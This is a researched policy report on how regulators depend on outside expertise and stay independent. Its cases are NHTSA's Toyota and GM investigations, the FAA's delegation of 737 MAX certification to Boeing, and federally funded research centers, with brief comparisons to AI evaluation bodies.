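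NASA did not find the electronics to be a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described, but it added that failing to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful when he announced the results. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said, ending with "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. The engineers' wording was public, so anyone could compare the two statements, but most people probably heard only LaHood's.

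Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm whose clients have included lawyers suing carmakers, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. Circuits Assembly's *Tin Whiskers a Culprit in Toyota UA* reported the firm's allegation that Toyota and its consultants, Exponent, had heavily influenced the study. The firm had an interest in the dispute, but its complaint about secrecy is fair, because outsiders could not rerun the software analysis without Toyota's code.

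In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry, the model year NASA had focused on. A software expert who had studied the source code for much longer than NASA testified that it contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration. The verdict was not an engineering finding, and nobody showed that a bug had caused that crash, but it suggests that ten months of work by borrowed NASA experts had not settled whether the software could be at fault.

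### Learning enough to buy well

NHTSA had also paid for a National Research Council study of how it should oversee car electronics in general. The study committee reported in January 2012. It accepted NASA's result but found it "troubling" that NHTSA could not convincingly answer public concerns about electronic throttles, according to a summary reposted by the blog Osceola Garage (2012). The committee considered these throttles simple and mature compared with what carmakers were developing by then.

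Louis Lanzerotti, who chaired the committee behind the Transportation Research Board's *The Safety Challenge and Promise of Automotive Electronics* (2012), thought it unrealistic to expect NHTSA to hire and keep people with every kind of specialist knowledge in such a fast-moving field. The committee suggested a standing advisory committee as one way to reach outside experts. It also wanted the agency to learn more about how manufacturers design safety into electronics and about faults that may leave no physical trace, Claims Journal (2012) reported. The report recommended that NHTSA draw up a long-term strategy for this work.

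The advice in effect describes a smart buyer. NHTSA needed a few people who knew the subject well enough to notice when the agency lacked expertise, choose the right outsiders, and explain the answer to a sceptical public. It did not need to employ 33 NASA engineers permanently. Borrowing them worked as well as it did partly because NASA does not depend on carmakers for business, but it happened only after years of complaints and pressure from Congress.

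Congress acted on some of this in its 2012 transportation law, which required NHTSA to set up an internal council on vehicle electronics, software and emerging technologies. But the defects office, which decides what to investigate, continued to have trouble with skills. The Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, had found in October 2011 that the office had no systematic process for deciding when to call in outside experts or the agency's own Ohio center, so it could overlook a hard case because nobody there recognised it as hard.

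The General Motors ignition switch showed how much harm that could do. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA staff had noticed airbag failures in these cars in 2007 but decided against a formal investigation. GM had kept important information from them, but when the inspector general reviewed the defects office in 2015, staff who interpreted its statistical tests said they had no training or background in statistics. A 2023 audit by the inspector general found that the office was still missing its own deadlines for investigations.

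### The former colleagues at Toyota

Toyota's regulatory staff included people NHTSA had trained. Bloomberg reported in February 2010 that two former NHTSA employees had helped Toyota end at least four of the agency's inquiries into unintended acceleration. Christopher Tinto, who ran regulatory affairs in Toyota's Washington office, joined from the agency in 1994, and Christopher Santucci, who worked for Tinto, did the same in 2003.

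Santucci testified about this in a lawsuit. In 2004, while NHTSA was looking into complaints about Camrys, he discussed the scope of the inquiry with agency staff. The agency then left out longer incidents in which drivers said braking had not worked, a decision about the inquiry's design rather than the interpretation of its results. It may have had an honest reason, since a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake will also report that the brakes failed. But a pedal trapped under a mat can also cause a long incident in which the driver reports that braking did not work.

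This still falls short of proven capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Toyota had access and an interest, and the agency narrowed an inquiry in a way that suited the company, but the agency might have decided the same way if strangers had made the case. The former employees may have been persuasive because they understood how the agency reasoned or because its staff trusted them, and the outcome would look the same from outside.

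Congress responded in the same 2012 law. For two years after leaving, NHTSA officials who worked on vehicle safety may not contact the agency on a manufacturer's behalf to influence a safety matter, and manufacturers may not employ them to do so. The law also required the inspector general to review the department's rules on communication with former employees. The ban is aimed at what happened in the Toyota case, but a former official can still join a carmaker the day after leaving and advise colleagues on how to handle the agency, as long as somebody else contacts it.

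### Driving software after the 2025 cuts

Software that steers, brakes and accelerates is a much harder subject than an electronic throttle. NHTSA had begun to build a staff for it, setting up a small office for vehicle automation safety in 2023. In February 2025 the agency dismissed about 4% of its employees as part of the Trump administration's federal workforce cuts, which hit that office especially hard. In May, Reuters reported that resignations and early retirements would bring the agency's total loss to more than a quarter of its staff.

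The cuts also raised a question about NHTSA's independence, because Elon Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting effort while the agency was investigating the driving software of Tesla, the carmaker he runs. The head of a company under investigation had influence over the investigators' jobs, and no rule about contact with former employees could have prevented that. Nobody has shown that Musk picked the posts that were cut, and the administration was also cutting staff at many agencies that had nothing to do with cars.

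NHTSA kept opening investigations after the losses. In October 2025 it opened one into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance software had run red lights and crossed into the wrong lanes. To open a case, the defects office has to screen the complaints and judge that they are serious. To finish it, the office has to work out why the software behaved as it did, whether it would do so again, and whether the manufacturer's proposed fix removes the fault or only makes it rarer. The automation specialists would have done much of that work, and NHTSA now has fewer of them.

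NHTSA can buy some of the labour. It has given the Transportation Research Center in Ohio a five-year contract for research on vehicle electronics, which covers simulated tests of automated driving, component tests and analysis of crash data. The agency's published checks on driver assistance remain small, with five vehicles chosen for model year 2025. Buying a car from a dealer, a safeguard that works well for crash tests, offers less protection here because a manufacturer can change the driving software overnight. The car NHTSA bought in January may behave differently by the time a contractor has finished testing it.

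## What happens when manufacturers' employees certify for the regulator?

Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards, but aircraft makers need government approval before a plane can enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each model by issuing a type certificate, and every finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA has too few engineers to do all the checks these certificates require, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on the government's behalf.

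This delegation goes further than any work NHTSA contracts out, because a Boeing engineer can decide that a Boeing design meets the legal standard. It gives the FAA access to employees who know the product intimately. But some of those employees knew of hazards in the 737 MAX's new flight control software and did not tell the FAA before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

### From individual designees to company units

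Congress first let the government delegate this kind of work in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). For decades the FAA delegated engineering work to individual private engineers, some of them company employees and others independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Engineers who worked for a manufacturer were paid by the company but appointed by the FAA.

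The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme in 2005 and had it fully in place by 2009. Under ODA, the agency authorises a company to have a unit of its own employees make findings for the government. Unit members can approve designs, witness tests, inspect parts and issue certificates.

The change let experienced companies such as Boeing appoint their own unit members with little FAA involvement. Boeing also paid and supervised its members. Members with a concern now generally had to take it to Boeing's managers and advisers, who decided what to pass on to the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this filter because its specialists had been handling too many individual inquiries.

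Under FAA rules, unit members doing delegated work are legally distinct from their employer and must act independently of it, and the company must protect them from interference. A former Boeing safety engineer who worked under both the old system and the newer one thought the newer one had weakened the incentive to act independently. Under the old system, the engineer told The Seattle Times, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there." *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, includes these remarks.

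The FAA still issues the type certificate, oversees the manufacturer's unit and can keep any task it chooses. It intended to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. But in 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

### Why the FAA delegates

Manufacturers employ the people who know a new aircraft best. The House committee, though a harsh critic of the programme, accepts that aviation authorities around the world delegate to use that knowledge. AI developers, who test their own models before release, could make the same argument. Delegation also saves taxpayers money. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the crashes, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 employees. Replacing the unit with federal staff would have meant hiring hundreds of engineers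 and inspectors, and competing for them with Boeing, which already employed them.

US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers did most of their own certification work. At a 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz called ODA important to both aviation safety and American competitiveness, and warned against legislating for its own sake.

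The record shows that heavy delegation can coexist with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence of the quality of recent certification, because most planes in the air are years old and crews and airlines also prevent accidents. It also leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, because both planes belonged to foreign airlines. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head could still tell an international audience that there had been "one fatality in 10 years".

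### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS acted on false readings, and the pilots could not recover.

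MCAS was the kind of new feature the FAA was supposed to examine itself. The agency at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. It also delegated more of the certification work overall as the project went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane.

The unit's members were competent enough to notice trouble. The House Transportation Committee found several occasions on which they knew something important about MCAS that the FAA did not:

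- In 2013 a unit member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. Boeing staff feared that presenting it as new would bring "a greater certification and training impact".
- In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations during a flight, a unit member asked whether other pilots could cope. Boeing reviewed the question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.
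- Several members knew that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

Boeing disputes the first point. It told the committee that the team had agreed to keep calling the system MCAS. But according to the same record, that name was only for internal use, and staff would describe the system externally as an addition to speed trim.

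The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an outside team commissioned by the FAA, reported on the plane's flight controls in October 2019. It concluded that the agency had been unable to judge independently whether Boeing's unit had handled MCAS properly, and that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have seen that the system could overpower the other flight controls. Hindsight makes such problems easier to see, but Boeing's employees had raised related concerns without it.

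The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) reached a similar conclusion in February 2021. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the unit's structure did not ensure its members were independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This partly supports their defence that the certification complied with the rules, but it makes the staffing problem look worse, because it suggests that people who had noticed a hazard could keep it from the regulator without breaking the rules.

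The House committee called the result regulatory capture. The evidence of company intent is stronger here than in the Toyota case, because a Boeing document gives the reason for playing down MCAS. But hiding a feature from an agency is deception, which is different from capture. Two other disputes provide better evidence of capture. FAA senior managers overruled the agency's own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in ways that suited Boeing. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that Boeing's efforts caused those decisions.

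### Forty-five overseers for 1,500 representatives

The Joint Authorities team counted 45 employees in the FAA's Boeing office, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The inspector general counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. By either count, the office had one employee for roughly every 35 unit members and one engineer for more than 60. The engineers did certification work as well as oversight. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of those staff were new to the work.

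No single staffing ratio suits every delegated unit, and the FAA had no good way to work out the right one for each. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, a 2015 audit by the inspector general, found that the agency's staffing model left out each ODA company's size, type of work and project complexity. Many of the problems FAA overseers found were paperwork errors.

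In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned about a planned reorganisation. They said it would reduce engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and that the FAA's Boeing office was already concentrating on meeting the company's certification needs. Unions have an interest in more jobs for their members, but the inspector general, who had no such interest, had raised related concerns about the agency's capacity.

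The shortage also limited what the FAA's engineers knew. The Joint Authorities team thought those reviewing the MAX "may not have had the technical insight, due to lack of involvement" to judge whether it complied. Engineers learn a system by working through its certification, so with each task it handed over, the FAA lost a chance to learn what it needed to check the result.

Some members of Boeing's unit were meanwhile feeling pressure from the company. In a survey Boeing conducted in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In its summary, the House committee wrote that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure, a stronger claim than its own account of the survey supports. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they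 knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

FAA staff reported pressure too. The agency commissioned MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, to survey its aviation safety organisation between October 2019 and February 2020. In the aircraft certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One survey respondent compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the aviation safety organisation replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

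### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it.

Since January 2022, manufacturers have needed the FAA's approval for each new unit member they select. The employer still proposes the candidates and pays them. The law also bars the FAA from delegating certification tasks on safety-critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind those features, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). A central failure in the MAX was Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS much faster than its own test pilot did.

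Other provisions required the FAA to act to eliminate or minimise interference, and it can now impose larger fines. Its earlier penalties were small for a company of Boeing's size. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases that included allegations of undue pressure and an improperly structured unit.

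To carry out the law, the FAA issued a notice in September 2022 requiring companies to report allegations of interference to the agency. A revised notice a year later encouraged unit members and the FAA to communicate openly, which Boeing's old filter had discouraged.

Boeing also separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to hear unit members' concerns.

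### What the expert panel found

The law also required an outside panel to examine how well this was working. The panel's 24 members included specialists from NASA and the FAA, and one of its two chairs came from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. Another member, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Over almost a year, the panel studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024, without dissent.

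The panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, which decide who is put on unpaid leave first. The manager who set a unit member's pay could also take part in the annual review of that member's delegated work. Some engineers in the unit said they had a new supervisor on paper but still reported to the old one. Boeing could not give the panel any measurements showing whether its reforms had worked.

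Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, so those employees may have been guarded in what they told the panel. But the panel relied mostly on interviews and surveys, and could not say how often retaliation took place. It did establish that Boeing had left the means of retaliation in place and that unit members knew this.

In interviews, FAA employees described cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's own overseers without consulting them. FAA managers could therefore still side with Boeing against a unit member who stood up to the company. The FAA was also losing experienced staff who oversaw the unit, just as Boeing was losing experienced unit members.

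The panel also recommended that FAA employees stop pressing unit members for information outside their delegated tasks, for example about suppliers or quality control. It saw these matters as the responsibility of Boeing or the FAA themselves. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the lesson of MCAS, where unit members kept quiet partly because they had no duty to speak. But if unit members inform the agency about everything, their colleagues will probably be less willing to talk to them, and some employees were already wary of discussing compliance with them. A better rule might require members to report any safety concern about the system they are certifying, including one their managers have dismissed, without making them responsible for the rest of the factory.

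### What the inspector general found in the factories

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Factory photographs taken after a repair showed the plug closed without some of the bolts meant to hold it in place.

That October the inspector general published an audit of how the FAA oversaw Boeing's factories, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT OIG, 2024). Production checks should be easier to delegate and oversee than design approval, because inspectors compare finished parts with an approved drawing and do not have to decide whether the drawing is safe.

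The auditors reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The agency had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and 15 had remained unresolved for more than a year. Boeing used to take almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation, but after it updated its procedures in June 2023, it took no more than seven days. However, Boeing still left out details that the FAA needed to judge whether the company's investigations were sound.

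It isn't clear how much pressure these cases represent, because allegations may be unfounded and a better reporting system produces more allegations. The delay matters more, because a unit member who complains and hears nothing for a year has little reason to complain again.

The auditors also found that the FAA had trouble learning from its own inspections. The agency completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, when only 54 were required. Its inspectors often relied on their own experience to choose what to examine, and rarely worked outside the weekday first shift, although some assembly steps took place only at other times. Boeing and its suppliers are supposed to inspect an early example of each part in full to prove that the manufacturing process works. Only one of the seven sections of the 787's fuselage had a completed inspection, and neither Boeing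 nor the FAA had noticed. On at least three occasions, FAA inspectors accepted "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset" as part of the explanation for a supplier's repeated failures.

An inspector who understood manufacturing well would probably have rejected that explanation. This part of the audit concerns the FAA's skill more than its independence, and giving Boeing's unit less to do would not by itself have fixed the problem. The same is true of the blowout, because FAA inspectors had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate since November 2019, including the one for the plane with the missing bolts.

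The FAA was nonetheless preparing to let Boeing's unit issue certificates again. Its oversight officials had requested this in August 2023, and the official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality. The auditors ran a regression on the same official's data, from more than 900 inspections, and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three more per inspection by the end. Either worse planes or stricter inspectors could explain the rise, but it does not support the claim of steady improvement. The managers behind the request did not know that the agency was still investigating allegations of pressure on unit members.

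The FAA could not show the auditors any criteria for deciding when Boeing should get the authority back. It accepted all 16 of their recommendations, including one to set specific and measurable criteria, which it promised to do by 30 September 2025.

### Returning the certificates to Boeing

Boeing's broader ODA authorisation came up for renewal before that deadline. In 2022 the FAA had extended it for three years instead of the usual five, so that Boeing could show improvement in areas such as independence and interference. In April 2025 Senator Cantwell asked the agency whether Boeing had met the conditions of that extension and what criteria it would have to meet to regain the certificates. In May the FAA renewed the authorisation for another three years.

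On 29 September 2025, the day before its deadline for the criteria, the FAA let Boeing's unit resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) cited a thorough review of production quality, and said the change would free its inspectors to watch critical assembly stages and check that employees could report problems without fear.

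Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's was a sensible way to test the unit, because both groups checked planes from the same factories. If Boeing's inspectors were passing planes that the FAA's would have questioned, Boeing's should have recorded fewer problems. The FAA (2026) announced on 17 July that the two groups' findings had been comparable over eight months, and from 20 July Boeing could issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes.

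That is better evidence than the agency had in 2023, but the FAA's announcement gave no figures for the number or seriousness of the problems found, and outsiders cannot check what "comparable" meant. Boeing's unit also knew that the government would be doing the same job the following week. Pressure to deliver planes may be harder to resist now that the comparison has stopped. FAA managers had told the auditors that unit members were most exposed to pressure at the final inspection, because it is the last step before Boeing can deliver a plane. When the agency did these inspections, it controlled the schedule, so Boeing could not present a plane without notice and ask for a quick decision.

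The FAA's argument for moving inspectors to the production line is still good. By the final inspection, workers have covered up much of the plane, but an inspector on the line who sees a door panel go back without its bolts can have the mistake corrected on the spot. De Luis drew a different lesson from the same history at the Senate hearing two years earlier. He said that for two decades each law renewing the FAA's authority had shifted more responsibility to manufacturers, and he urged Congress to increase the agency's oversight of Boeing at all levels and keep pressing for structural change at the company.

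Both positions depend on the FAA having enough capable inspectors, and it is short of them. Mitch Behm, the Department of Transportation's acting inspector general, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that vacancies and unplanned retirements had left some FAA offices unable to do their jobs properly (Behm 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). He gave the example of the office that oversees maintenance at United Airlines, where 33% of inspector posts were empty. The agency sometimes used video for inspections that would normally need to be done in person.

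These figures describe the oversight of airlines, not of Boeing, where the FAA says it has added inspectors since the blowout. But neither of its announcements about the certificates gives the number of inspectors who will work on the production line. If the agency has enough of them, returning the certificates could give it a better view of how Boeing builds planes. If it doesn't, the unit will do the final check with less of the supervision meant to compensate for giving it that job.

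## Do federally funded research centers stay independent?

Boeing's certification staff knew the 737 MAX better than the FAA did, but they worked for the company whose plane they were judging. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) lets a US agency hire comparable expertise from an organisation that has nothing to sell. A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm runs the center, and the agency sponsors it for years at a time. These centers have a good record of keeping experts independent of the companies they assess, but they have been much less independent of the agencies that fund them.

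### The terms of the bargain

The terms are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how US agencies buy goods and services. The long-standing version is section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In 2025 the government rewrote it as subpart 35.4 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, part of a drive to shorten the whole regulation. The main terms are the same in both:

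- The sponsor and the center sign an agreement for up to five years, which they can renew again and again. People who do not have to win the next contract can more easily deliver bad news, and the stability helps the center to recruit.
- The center may see government and supplier data, including trade secrets, that an ordinary contractor could not. It depends less on whatever a company chooses to show it.
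- The center may not bid against firms for federal contracts, except for the job of running an FFRDC, or use its access to compete with them. Companies can open their files without helping a rival.
- The center must work in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.
- Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has kept its expertise and objectivity. The head of the agency makes the final decision.

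The sponsor conducts this review itself, and the duty of disclosure is to the sponsor, not the public. The regulation also encourages centers to offer a "quick response capability", which can make independence harder to maintain. RAND, an early center, deliberately settled in California so that officials would not interrupt it with daily requests, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995) by the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former technology advisory agency.

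The regulation does not set pay, but pay is a large part of why the centers exist. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) traces the first ones to the Second World War, when limits on salaries and hiring kept the military from employing the researchers it needed. A center's staff are not civil servants, so it can pay them more than the government pays its own employees. Long sponsorship also gives staff time to learn a subject in depth.

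Before an agency sets up a center, it must have enough expertise to evaluate the center's work objectively, so a center cannot replace the agency's own experts. The 1984 policy letter that set the first government-wide terms for centers also excluded organizations that mainly do routine quality control and testing, which would have ruled out NHTSA's crash laboratories. A center is better suited to designing tests and judging unusual results.

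The 2025 rewrite left these terms largely intact. Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a law firm's marked-up comparison of the old and new text, shows that the government deleted whole sections on ordinary research contracts, including one on how to describe the work, but mostly simplified the wording on FFRDCs. The Pentagon has used the new text since 1 February 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*.

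### How a missile contractor's conflict produced the Aerospace Corporation

In February 1954 an Air Force committee reported that the United States could develop an intercontinental missile by 1960. Neither industry nor the Air Force had the competence to manage such a project, according to a declassified record released by the NRO, the US spy satellite agency. The Air Force hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation as its systems engineer, to work out how the parts fit together and oversee the companies that made them. It gave the firm access to government plans and to the other contractors' proprietary data.

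Ramo-Wooldridge's contract barred it from hardware work but did not restrict its financial backer, Thompson Products, which supplied car and aircraft parts. In 1958 the two companies merged into what became TRW. The missile advisers became a wholly owned subsidiary, now called the Space Technology Laboratories, so a group that could read other manufacturers' secrets belonged to a company that could compete with them.

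Congress investigated, and in September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning the laboratories into a nonprofit like RAND. TRW did not want to give them up, so the Air Force asked a committee of private citizens to set up a new organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, which was founded on 3 June 1960. Within a week it had a $1 million contract and a $5 million advance, and after six months it had more than 1,700 employees.

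Aerospace could grow that fast because three-quarters of its staff came from the Space Technology Laboratories. It also bought its first buildings from them and kept them as a subcontractor until it could take over the work. The Air Force had removed the owner's interest in selling missiles and kept most of the expertise. The engineers may still have felt loyal to their old colleagues, and the Office of Technology Assessment does not report whether anyone checked. An AI laboratory's evaluators could move to a nonprofit in the same way, but they would also have to give up their shares in the laboratory.

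Separating analysts from the rest of a company, a lighter remedy, had already failed. In 1957 the Air Force hired Melpar, a maker of test equipment, to run an analysis office. Melpar tried to keep the analysts physically and organisationally apart, but other firms and the Air Force's own research command still objected. A new nonprofit called ANSER took over in 1958. RAND had left its first parent, the Douglas Aircraft Company, over a similar conflict of interest.

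The Air Force also avoided using a commercial contractor to integrate the radars, computers and control centers of its air defense system. It gave the work to MITRE, a nonprofit that split off from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958. MITRE took on air traffic control work for the FAA a year later, and it surveyed the agency's safety staff after the 737 MAX crashes.

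Aerospace's access to manufacturers came from their contracts with the Air Force as well as from its own legal form. The Air Force, as the customer, wrote in clauses that gave Aerospace a right to see the manufacturers' facilities, staff and information. A research center sponsored by an AI evaluation body would have no similar leverage over a developer that sells mostly to the public, unless a law or a government purchase provided it.

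### The analysts behind weapons testing

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is a closer precedent for an AI evaluation body, because its staff judge products that others have built. In 1947 the Pentagon set up a group to assess the armed services' competing claims about their weapons. By the mid-1950s officials worried that the group was performing badly. The Pentagon created IDA in 1956 to give the group technical support and recruit better scientists.

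At first, one person directed research for the government group and also ran the IDA division that supported it, so it was hard to tell the two organisations apart or know who was responsible for the finished reports. After a congressional investigation, the Pentagon abolished such dual posts in 1962 and took a government review board out of IDA's daily work. Many officers objected that the military would lose control of the studies. The Pentagon then gave its group back some control, but moved the IDA division out of the building.

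The Pentagon sharply cut the staff of its operational test office in 2025, and IDA now supplies much of the office's analysis. The case for using outsiders is that officers and civil servants may find it hard to criticise equipment their superiors ordered. IDA's researchers have a different employer and do not depend on those superiors for promotion.

The best figures on IDA's staff date from December 1992, when it had 832 employees, including 425 researchers, 62% of whom held doctorates. Its funding for fiscal year 1994 was $108 million, or about $130,000 per employee. Aerospace had about 3,600 staff and MITRE's defense center about 3,700. IDA's research staff was more than four times as large as the UK institute's technical staff is now, though it covered subjects ranging from aircraft to codebreaking.

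### Finding neutral experts on nuclear waste

A 1982 law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the job of licensing a deep underground store for the country's most radioactive waste, later planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The commission expected the process to take 20 years or more, and it needed contractors who would stay throughout and had no conflict of interest with any party to its hearings. Many of the leading specialists worked at laboratories run by the Energy Department, which would be applying for the license.

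In October 1987 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit in San Antonio, to run a new federally funded research and development center, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. The NRC had renewed the contract seven times by 2023 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight*, 2023). A 2009 conference paper, *Independent, Objective, and Transparent Regulatory Decision Making*, describes "stringent" conflict-of-interest screening for the center's experts.

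A survey from the late 1990s shows how scarce neutral experts were. The commission might have had to regulate more Energy Department sites, which would have made it awkward to keep using the department's laboratories as advisers. Its staff therefore looked for replacements in 28 technical areas, and 72 companies and universities responded. *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Travers, 1999) reports that the staff found no suitable replacement in four areas. In 23 of the other 24, at least some respondents had a potential conflict, and in seven of those, every suitable candidate did.

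One of those areas was criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. All the companies that applied could do the work, but all had a significant potential conflict of interest because they had long worked at Energy Department nuclear sites. A closer review can find that a potential conflict is not a real one, and the commission could grant waivers.

The commission could sometimes avoid conflicts of interest by giving work to the San Antonio center. It did this when the laboratory it had proposed for a review of spent nuclear fuel turned out to have a significant conflict. But the center's charter covered nuclear waste, so the commission could not move all its work there.

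### What happens when the sponsor is unhappy

RAND, which worked mainly for the Air Force, declined to support the service's position on its B-70 bomber. In 1961 the Air Force planned to cut its funding for RAND by half, to $7 million. The Pentagon restored the money before the budget reached Congress, but relations stayed poor. In 1963 perhaps 900 of RAND's 1,100 employees worked on Air Force projects, and ten years later about 400 of its 1,000 did. The bomber dispute was one cause, and another was the Air Force's resentment of RAND's work for the Secretary of Defense, the service's superior.

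The Army went further. In 1961 it wanted to remove Ellis Johnson, the director of its Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University ran. The university would not dismiss him, and the two agreed to end the contract. The Army then opened a new center, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), whose initials, a senior member of the old staff joked, stood for "Relax and Cooperate". It transferred the old center's projects to RAC, along with its staff, who kept the same pay.

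Today's terms give a center limited protection against losing its sponsor. An agency that drops a center must tell the other agencies that use it and give them a chance to take over as sponsor. If none does, the center has to close. A center with several sponsors is safer, as RAND was, although the Air Force saw RAND's work for other clients as disloyal.

A strong parent organisation can also negotiate better terms. When the Navy wanted the University of Rochester to take over its analysis center in 1967, the university insisted on reserving 23% of the center's budget for research the center chose itself. The contract also provided for wider distribution of the center's studies. The acquisition regulation does not guarantee either term, so a testing body that wanted to publish its work would have to write that into the sponsoring agreement.

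A sponsor can harm a center without meaning to. The San Antonio center ran at a loss for several years, including a $1.5 million loss in fiscal year 2022. SwRI said the NRC also owed it $599,414 for 89 finished jobs, because the commission had asked it to hold back its final bills. These were an average of 1,182 days overdue. The inspector general attributed the delay to a shortage of staff to close out contracts, and did not connect it with any of the center's findings. The commission's recent renewals have also guaranteed only one year, with four more at its option, which is short for a relationship that is supposed to let experts speak freely.

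### Mission growth and spending ceilings

A research center has a strong incentive to find new work when its original purpose ends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received its last money from the Nuclear Waste Fund in fiscal year 2011, and its work on Yucca Mountain stopped. Its research center in San Antonio moved on to other kinds of nuclear waste, earthquake reviews after the Fukushima accident, uranium mill sites and fire safety.

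Its charter contract still shrank. The commission's 2002 award was for $86.2 million (NRC, *Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, 2002). Later five-year renewals were worth almost $76 million (SwRI 2012) and at most $52 million (SwRI 2018). These figures probably overstate the decline, because from 2014 the commission placed some other work under a separate contract.

The center also sought work beyond other NRC projects. An undated brochure, SwRI's *Engineering and Technical Support for Risk-informed License Applications*, offers its services to "nuclear facility operators and regulators". Working for both sides had disqualified many contractors. The center may screen each job for conflicts, and the inspector general found in 2023 that the commission had met all the requirements for renewal. But a sponsor reading the brochure should want to know which operators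 had hired the center, and for what.

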